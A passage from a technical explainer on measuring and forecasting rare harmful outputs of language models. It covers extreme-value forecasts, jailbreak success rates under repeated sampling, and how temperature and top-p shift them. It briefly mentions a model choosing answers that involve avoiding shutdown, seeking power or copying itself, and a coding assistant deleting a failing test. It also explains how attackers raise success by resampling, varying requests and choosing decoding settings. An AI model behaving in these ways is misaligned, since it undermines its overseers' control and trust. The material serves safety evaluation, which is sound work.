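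The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three kinds of distribution. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Theory doesn't establish that these scores are of the Gumbel kind. Jones and colleagues support the choice with an analogy to how a model's prediction error falls during training, and then test it on data.

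### Three kinds of risk

The first quantity they forecast is worst-query risk, the highest per-prompt rate among n deployment queries. In the example, it is 12.9% for 100,000 queries. The same line gives the behavior frequency, the share of queries whose rate is above a threshold. For a threshold of 10%, that share is about one in 51,000, or 0.002%.

They forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one hit when each query gets one answer, by simulating a deployment. For each simulated query, they draw a random position in the distribution of rates. They use the measured rate if the position falls within the range the evaluation covered, and the rate predicted by the line if it falls in the top 1/m. They then multiply the chances of no hit across all queries and subtract the product from one to get the aggregate risk.

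Most of the tests covered dangerous chemical and biological information. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. To save time, Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of a specific answer, or of a key word in it, from the tested model's token probabilities instead of sampling. For worst-query risk, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast this risk for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

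They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. This makes −ln p log-normal, whereas in Biroli's model the rate p itself is log-normal. Errors are in base-10 log units, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
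| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 5,000) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 300) |

The line is clearly better than the baseline, but a factor of 50 is still a large error. The errors also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline hardly improved.

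The aggregate-risk forecasts used 1,000 evaluation queries to predict risk in deployments of up to 500,000 queries. The error grew only from 1.1 at 10,000 queries to 1.4 at 500,000, which is encouraging for forecasts of larger deployments. But if a forecast of 1% is off by a factor of 20, the true risk could be 20%, so the forecasts are more useful for detecting a risk than for ruling one out. They also measure only the risk of one exact sentence, and a real user could get the same information in many other wordings.

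The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, and the baseline did so in 72%. Even a perfect version of the line would underestimate it in about 63% of cases, rather than the half that Jones and colleagues expect of an unbiased method. This is because the line forecasts the rate that one query in n exceeds, and the chance that at least one of n random queries exceeds that rate is 1 − (1−1/n)^n, or about 63%. The 34% figure therefore suggests that the line tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer direction. Jones and colleagues report a similar tendency in a separate experiment, where the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

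### Tests closer to real use

A smaller test used actual sampling. Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 for substances whose key word appeared very rarely, and measured how often the answers contained the key word. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest rate among 1,000 to 10,000 deployment queries. The average logarithmic error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest rate in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When the highest rate rose from below 50% in evaluation to above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the change 75% of the time.

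These errors are much smaller than in the main tests, partly because the forecasts extrapolated less far and the rates were higher. Sampling also adds a bias, since the top ten will include queries whose measured rates were high by chance. If 1,000 queries all had a true rate of 1% and each were sampled 100 times, the highest measured rate would be 5% or more about 97% of the time. The deployment rates in this experiment also came from sampling, so the forecast and the outcome share some of this bias, and the measured error doesn't include the shared part.

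Jones and colleagues also forecast actions no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a user's first message, for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

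The errors rose to 14 points for the forecast and 18 for the baseline when the test included only questions where every evaluation prompt left the probability of the bad answer at 50% or less. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, but its advantage over the baseline is small. For behavior frequency the advantage remained large, with logarithmic errors of 1.05 for the forecast and 4.10 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also point out that a model's answers to two-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

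### Where the forecasts fail

Both kinds of forecast can miss nonzero rates that the test did not detect. Under the beta-binomial model, a group of prompts with rates of one in a million looks the same after 100 samples as a group with rates of zero. Jones and colleagues' line can miss a small cluster of very dangerous queries if none of them are in the evaluation set. By the rule of three, a cluster that makes up 0.3% of all queries has a 5% chance of being missed in 1,000 draws, and the ten highest rates in the test give no information about a cluster of a different kind.

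The line can also overestimate, because it always approaches 100% as the number of queries grows, just as the Beta curve does as attempts grow. If a separate filter stopped 95% of harmful answers for every query, no query could have a rate above 5%, but the line fitted to the top ten would eventually exceed that.

Small errors in the slope matter more in longer forecasts. In the example where −ln p shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is 12.9% at 100,000 queries and 67% at a billion. If −ln p shrank by a quarter instead, the forecasts would be 7.5% and 44%, and if it shrank by 40%, they would be 19% and 81%. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts could extend to billions of queries, but they tested them over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six.

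The drifting exponent that Biroli measured causes a similar problem when predicting rates at more attempts. A tester who measured the exponent of Biroli's curve for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 100 attempts and kept it fixed would predict that the share of prompts with no hit falls tenfold by 10,000 attempts. On the curve itself, it falls about a hundredfold. If half the prompts had no hit after 100 attempts, the fixed exponent would give 5% with no hit after 10,000, and the curve would give 0.5%. The at-least-once rates, 95% and 99.5%, look close, but the number of prompts with no hit differs by a factor of ten.

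A change in the mix of queries can distort a forecast just as much. If harmful requests are ten times as common in deployment as they were in a beta test, the mean rate rises about tenfold, and a forecast 9.5% chance of at least one hit becomes about 63%. Feng and colleagues give a formula for an attacker who repeats one request within ordinary traffic. If a share h of the N prompts comes from the attacker, the attacker makes N × h attempts, so 100,000 prompts with 1% from the attacker contain 1,000 attempts. A tenfold error in h therefore produces a tenfold error in the number of attempts.

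The choice of judge can also matter more than forecast error. For Augmentation against Llama-3.1-8B at 1,000 attempts, the rates from Feng and colleagues' two judges differ by almost ten points, yet the forecast for each judge was within 1.2 points of its measured rate. A forecast can therefore predict a judge's verdicts accurately without predicting how many answers are harmful.

Adaptive users break the assumption that each prompt has a fixed rate. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that use the result of one attempt to shape the next, such as repairing code after an error message or rewriting an attack after a refusal. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, but they expect real attackers to adjust their queries to the model. For such shifts, they mainly suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest rates in recent traffic to estimate how long the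 deployment can continue at low risk. A developer could then update the forecast as users change their behavior, but only after some of the new queries had reached the model.

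## How decoding temperature changes both rates

A forecast from test results assumes that each prompt keeps the rate it had during the test, but changing the temperature changes every prompt's rate. This can move the at-least-once rate by more than 50 percentage points while barely changing the average per-sample rate.

Let z_i be the logit of token i in a vocabulary of V tokens. The chance that the software draws token i at temperature T is:

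P(token i) = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + … + e^(z_V/T))

At temperature T = 1, the softmax function uses the logits unchanged. As T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely.

### A choice between two tokens

Suppose a reply can open with only two tokens, one leading to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer, and the harmful token has a probability of 1% at T = 1. Its odds are then 1 to 99, and sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the odds become 1 to 9,801 and the probability falls to about 0.01%. At T = 0.7 the odds are about 1 to 709, or 0.14%.

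The table also covers a prompt whose unsafe token has a probability of 60% at T = 1.

| Temperature | 1% token: per sample | 1% token: at least once in 100 | 60% token: per sample | 60% token: all of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 69.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 13.1% | 64.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 63.4% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 99.0% | 56.7% | 0.3% |

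A tester needs 299 samples at T = 1, but about 29,400 at T = 0.5, for a 95% chance of seeing the 1% token at least once. A tester who draws 1,000 samples at T = 0.5 has a 90% chance of finding no hits, even though users at T = 1 get the harmful answer 1% of the time.

When the unsafe token is the more likely one, lowering the temperature raises both the per-sample rate and the all-k rate. The at-least-once rate in 100 samples doesn't show this increase because it is practically 100% at every temperature in the table.

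### Temperature zero

Sampling divides the logits by the temperature T, which is impossible at T = 0, so the software instead uses greedy decoding, taking the token with the highest logit at every step. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, a prompt gets the same answer every time, so its per-sample rate is 0 or 1 and further samples add no information. For a set of prompts, the average per-sample rate and the at-least-once-in-k rate both equal the share of prompts whose single answer shows the behavior, whatever k is.

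That share can be a poor predictor of the share at other temperatures. In the two-token case, greedy decoding (T = 0) never produces the harmful answer if the unsafe token has a probability of 45% at T = 1, and always produces it if that probability is 55%. A small difference between two models can therefore look like a complete reversal under greedy decoding.

Repeated attempts can still help an attacker at T = 0 if each attempt uses a new random variation of the request. Each variation then has a rate of 0 or 1, so resampling it doesn't help. The rate for the request is the share of its variations that work, and trying more of them raises the at-least-once rate as usual.

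In practice, T = 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a logit, and servers that process many requests together may not use the same order each time. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. The change can then select a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

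Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 ordinary questions, ten times each, to two Anthropic models through a commercial service at T = 0. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures measure exact wording, and two answers that differ by a word usually show the same behavior.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured behavior directly by running each prompt with five random seeds at each temperature and counting the prompts that drew both refusals and compliance. Depending on the model, 5–12% of prompts had mixed results at T = 0, and 12–24% did at T = 1. Some of the mixed results at T = 0 came from noise in the judge, which alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5.

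With five samples, this count mostly finds prompts with middling rates. A prompt with a rate of 50% gives mixed results 94% of the time, but a prompt with a rate of 1% does so only 4.9% of the time. Many of the prompts that looked stable at T = 1 could therefore still produce a harmful answer within a few hundred attempts.

A model can have a failure rate above zero at T = 0 without any randomness. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small Google model, failed about 5.5% of the time at T = 0. A model that always fails on the same 5.5% of prompts and never on the rest would have the same rate. Only different verdicts on the same prompt would show that something varies, and that could be the judge rather than the model.

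### Removing unlikely tokens

Software often drops the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 100%. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. These uses of p and k are unrelated to the per-sample rate and the number of attempts.

With a threshold of 0.95, top-p sampling removes the 1% token in the example. The safe token has 99% of the probability, which exceeds the threshold, so the software keeps only that token. The rate of the harmful answer falls from 1% to exactly zero, and the at-least-once rate becomes zero for any number of attempts. The same rule can also raise a rate to 100% if the unsafe token has 95% or more of the probability.

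Software that applies temperature before truncation can bring the unsafe token back. At T = 1.5, the token has a probability of 4.5% and truncation still removes it. Above T = 1.56, its probability exceeds 5%, so it stays in and its rate jumps from zero to over 5%.

When many tokens are possible, whether top-p sampling keeps a token depends on its rank as well as its probability. With a 95% cutoff, a token is kept if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than 95%. If the safe openings include hundreds of different words with small probabilities, an unsafe word at 1% may rank near the top and be kept. If several different words can start a behavior, the cutoff may remove some of them and keep others.

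*Leak@k* (2025) shows how much these settings can matter for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. It measures how likely the knowledge is to reappear within k answers. With a method called RMU, the knowledge rarely reappeared when temperature and top-p were both 0.2, but leakage clearly grew with k when both were 1. With another method, NPO, the score stayed at 26% at every k and every setting, the same as under greedy decoding. The RMU experiment changed both settings together, so it can't show which mattered more.

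### Why whole outputs can behave differently

A harmful answer usually depends on many tokens, and temperature changes the probability of each one. In the earlier example, the coding assistant turned to the failing test with probability 1% and then deleted it 10% of the time, for a rate of 0.1%. If each step is a choice between two tokens, the probabilities at T = 0.5 are 0.01% and 1.2%, and the rate is 0.00012%. Halving the temperature makes the behavior about 800 times rarer, compared with about 100 times for the single 1% token.

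Suppose a behavior takes ten choices in a row, and the model makes each one with probability 63.1% at T = 1. The behavior's rate is then 0.631^10, or 1%. Because each choice is the more likely of two options, lowering the temperature makes the behavior more common. The rate is 100% at T = 0, 5.3% at T = 0.5 and 0.5% at T = 1.5.

Both this behavior and the single 1% token have a rate of 1% at T = 1, so a tester who samples only at T = 1 can't tell which way the rate will move when the temperature changes. If a reply to the same prompt can either start with the unlikely token or drift into the behavior over ten likely steps, the total rate is 5.3% at T = 0.5, 2.0% at T = 1 and 4.9% at T = 1.5, so testing only at T = 1 would measure the lowest of the three rates.

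At high temperatures, probability also shifts to the many thousands of irrelevant tokens in a real vocabulary. Suppose that at T = 1 a safe token has 98% probability, an unsafe one has 1%, and 100,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 1%. The unsafe token rises to 2.0% at T = 1.25, then falls to 1.5% at T = 1.5 and 0.3% at T = 2. The irrelevant tokens together have 20% at T = 1.25, 68% at T = 1.5 and 97% at T = 2. An answer sampled this way soon becomes nonsense. A careful judge would rate it harmless, but a keyword rule that looks for refusals would count it as a hit because it contains none.

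### When the average stays flat and the at-least-once rate climbs

A prompt set usually mixes prompts where the behavior is likely with prompts where it is rare, and changing the temperature moves their rates in opposite directions. Suppose that at T = 1, an unsafe token has a probability of 60% on 10 of 100 prompts and 1% on the other 90.

| Temperature | Average per-sample rate | At-least-once rate, k = 100 |
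|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.7 | 6.5% | 21.8% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 99.1% |

The average per-sample rate is the same at T = 0.5 and T = 1, because the increase on the 90 rare prompts cancels the decrease on the ten likely ones. The at-least-once-in-100 rate rises from 10.9% to 67.1%, because the rare prompts become much more likely to produce a hit within 100 samples, while nearly all of the likely prompts produce one at either temperature.

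Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 prompts from MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests, at different temperatures. The average success rate for one sample stayed mostly flat as the temperature rose, except at the highest temperatures. The per-prompt rates took many more different values, which greatly increased the entropy of their distribution, and fewer prompts stayed at 0%. The chance of at least one success in repeated samples also rose.

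At T = 0, each prompt's rate is either 0 or 1, so entropy is low but the variance across prompts is the highest that a given average allows. If the average per-sample rate p is constant, the at-least-once rate at k = 2 rises only if the variance falls, since it equals 1 − (1−p)² minus the variance. A higher temperature moves rates away from 0 and 1, which is why it raises the at-least-once rate even when the average per-sample rate stays the same.

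*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) has the clearest figures for both rates, from preliminary tests that sent harmful requests, without any attack, to three small open-weight models. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. At T = 0 there is only one sample per request. The third model is a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training.

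| Model | Temperature | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 8% | | | |
| | 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| | 1 | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 16% | | | |
| | 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| | 1 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B CB | 0 | 1% | | | |
| | 0.7 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| | 1 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

With one sample, T = 0 gave the highest rate or tied for it on every model, and there was no difference between T = 0.7 and T = 1. With 1,000 samples, T = 1 was ahead of T = 0.7 on every model, by 4 to 10 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, 100 samples at T = 1 reached 56%, close to the 61% reached with 1,000 samples at T = 0.7. A team that chose its temperature from single-sample rates would have picked T = 0 and missed most of the requests that this model eventually answers.

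Part of the gain at T = 1 may come from judge errors. The researchers noticed that answers became less coherent at higher temperatures, and measurements on Llama 3.1 8B up to T = 2 confirmed this. If the judge mistook some garbled answers for harmful ones, those errors would raise the last column most.

Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on k in early work on code generation. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attributed this to sampled programs being more diverse at higher temperatures, and recommended choosing the temperature separately for each k.

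This advice is reasonable for someone who wants working code, but it complicates comparisons, because a model's pass@1 and pass@100 may come from samples drawn at different temperatures. For some rival models, Chen and colleagues tried two or three temperatures and reported the best result. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, although with 164 problems and such large differences between models, this can't have changed the ranking much. Reporting the best result has a clearer purpose in a safety test, because an attacker who controls the temperature will also choose whichever works best.

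### Single-sample results that disagree

Other studies varied the temperature but judged success without counting repeated attempts, and their results point in several directions.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested existing attacks on Llama-2-7B with 50 harmful requests. One attack succeeded on one request (2%) at T = 0 and ten requests (20%) at T = 1. With so few successes, the exact 95% intervals are wide, at 0.05% to 10.6% and 10.0% to 33.7%, but the difference is still unlikely to be luck. It fits a set of prompts where the harmful answer is usually the less likely outcome, as in the first example. If each request has a fixed rate at T = 1, someone with ten attempts per request would succeed at least once on between 20% and 89% of the requests, depending on how much the rates differ between requests.

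Another attack in the same study had success rates between 0% and 18%, with no clear trend across temperatures. Park and colleagues rightly draw no strong conclusion from it, since a trend is hard to detect in 50 requests when rates are that low.

They mainly studied the system prompt, giving the model ordinary personality descriptions as instructions while keeping the attack the same. At T = 0, this moved the first attack's success rate from 2% to as much as 58%, and the gaps between system prompts narrowed as the temperature rose. Greedy decoding would exaggerate such differences if the instructions pushed many requests just past the point where the harmful continuation became the most likely one. For a third attack, however, the results under different system prompts were close together at T = 0 and moved apart at higher temperatures, so neither pattern is a general rule.

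Park and colleagues also point out that the original studies of these three attacks generated the model's answers at different temperatures (1.0, 0.7 and 0). If one attack's success rate can go from 2% to 20% between T = 0 and T = 1, a ranking of attacks based on those studies may partly reflect the temperatures they used.

Monteuuis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they changed the tested model's temperature from 0 to 1 during evaluation, success rates moved by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and the ranking of the attacks didn't change. They concluded that researchers don't need to report this temperature. Earlier in the paper, they had argued that success rates are sensitive to temperature, and that results can't be compared across studies because most papers neither fix nor report it.

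The study has too little data to settle the matter. If it had only 50 runs per setting, as its reported percentages suggest, the difference between two settings with success rates of 80% would have a standard deviation of about 8 points even if all the runs were independent. Repeated runs of the same ten prompts are less informative than independent runs. The study could easily have missed a real effect of 10 points, and some of the 18 points may be noise.

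The prompts in this test had also already worked on the model during the search for attacks. Such prompts tend to have high rates, and a high rate can go up or down with temperature, as the ten-step example shows, so one would expect a mix of increases and decreases. The test never measured an at-least-once rate, so it can't show that temperature is unimportant for repeated attempts. The 18-point limit is larger than many published differences between attacks.

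In a separate experiment, Monteuuis and colleagues varied the temperature while the attacks were searching for prompts. They again found no consistent effect for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with differences of up to 14 points. For a model with 70 billion parameters, success rose mildly with temperature, by up to 18 points. They acknowledge that the setting may be worth reporting for very large models, but they tested none above 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in bigger ones.

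An agent samples thousands of tokens in one run, so an unlucky token early on can affect everything that follows. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a test of two unnamed models on two benchmarks at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, with ten runs at each setting. Model E succeeded most often at around 0.85 and 1.0, and Model F at 0.55. The researchers had expected more varied attempts to help, but found that too much variety may reduce success.

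Model E was also more sensitive to temperature than Model F. The researchers suggest this is because Model E sampled from all tokens, while Model F used top-p 0.95 and top-k 64, which exclude the least likely tokens even at high temperature. This is plausible because the probabilities of those tokens grow fastest in the vocabulary example above. But the models differ in many other ways, so confirming the explanation would require testing one model with both settings.

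### Predicting the rate at an untested temperature

A formula that converts a rate from one temperature to another would save the compute needed to sample at every temperature. The simplest candidate replaces the rate p at T = 1 with p^(1/T). For small rates, this is nearly the same as the two-token rule. For example, both turn a rate of 1% into about 0.01% at T = 0.5.

Biroli found that this rule exaggerates the effect of temperature in both directions, predicting rates that are too low below T = 1 and too high above it. In his model, the rate for one variation of a prompt at temperature T is e^(−α−η/T). The quantity η varies between variations, and the temperature scales it. The quantity α belongs to the prompt and stays fixed. At T = 1 the rate is e^(−α−η), so a tester who has estimated α can solve for η and obtain the rate at any other temperature:

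p(T) = e^(−α(1−1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T)

If α is zero, Biroli's formula reduces to the simple rule. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average fitted α was 1.81. With that α, a variation with a rate of 1% at T = 1 would have a rate of 0.06% at T = 0.5, compared with 0.01% under the simple rule, and 2.5% at T = 1.5, compared with 4.6%. For 100 answers to that variation at T = 0.5, the at-least-once rate is 5.9% under Biroli's formula and 1.0% under the simple rule.

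To test the formula, Biroli estimated α from data at T = 1 and predicted the results at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. The test used 100 prompts, 100 variations of each and 300 answers per variation. At all four temperatures, the error was 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than under the simple rule. The text gives no absolute error, so the predictions could still be inaccurate.

In another of Biroli's experiments, on 30 prompts with four variations each, the judge flagged 3.1% of answers at T = 0.5, 5.6% at T = 1 and 9.8% at T = 1.5. Under the simple rule, the rate at T = 0.5 would be the average of the variations' squared rates at T = 1. Biroli chose variations with rates of at most 50%, so squaring at least halves each rate, and the average could be at most 2.8%. It would normally be much lower. The measured 3.1% therefore supports his finding that the simple rule overstates the effect of temperature.

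Because η can't be negative, the formula never predicts a lower rate at a higher temperature. It therefore can't describe prompts where the harmful answer is the likelier outcome, or where high temperatures turn the answer into nonsense. Biroli set the strength of the input variations so that typical rates were between 1% and 5%, which are mostly cases where a higher temperature should raise the rate. The formula should do worse on prompts that nearly always produce the harmful answer.

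The test also covered only one model, and most of the flags that the judge, Granite Guardian, raised on that model were wrong. Garbled answers at T = 1.5 may have added to the false positives. The formula may therefore have partly predicted how often this judge errs at each temperature.

### Default settings and what to report

If a tester doesn't choose a temperature, the software uses its default. Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on a personal computer, has a default of 0.8, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The researchers used this default for their 100-answer experiment because it is an ordinary setting, not one raised to make a model misbehave. They accept that greedy decoding can be a useful control, but argue that it hides the variation users meet in practice.

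The same study shows why reporting only the temperature is not enough. It ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at T = 0.8, with top-k at 40, top-p at 0.9 and a penalty on repeated tokens, which also changes the logits. It ran Qwen3 at T = 0.6, with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95. Differences between the three models therefore include the effect of their settings.

Using the same temperature for every model only partly solves the problem, because it can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. If one model's logits are all twice another's, it behaves at T = 1 like the other model at T = 0.5. Training can scale logits in this way. Testing each model at several temperatures avoids relying on one arbitrary shared temperature.

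The right temperature for a test depends on who can set it once the model is in use. An attacker with a copy of an open-weight model can choose any temperature and top-p threshold, so the relevant at-least-once rate is the highest across settings. If a provider fixes the temperature of a hosted model, outsiders can only test at that setting, and the provider should test there too. If callers can set the temperature, a test at the default reflects most ordinary use but not what a determined attacker could elicit.

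A published rate should come with at least these details:

- **Temperature and top-p**, together with top-k and any penalties. In the two-token example, a change from T = 1 to T = 0.5 moves the at-least-once rate from 63% to 1%, and a top-p threshold of 0.95 moves it to zero. If the provider fixes the temperature or doesn't disclose it, the report should state that.
- **The number of attempts k and the number of samples n per prompt.** A temperature effect that is invisible at k = 1 can be worth 10 points at k = 1,000, and n shows whether the tester measured the rate at that k or extrapolated to it.
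- **The exact model version and the dates of the test.** A provider can change the model, its default settings or the servers it runs on while the public name stays the same.

For example, a developer might write that it sampled version 2.1 of its model 1,000 times on each of 200 prompts in March, with T = 1 and top-p = 1, and that 3% of prompts had at least one confirmed hit in k = 100 attempts. If the developer also tested at T = 0, it should report that result separately, because an average of the two would describe a setting that nobody uses.
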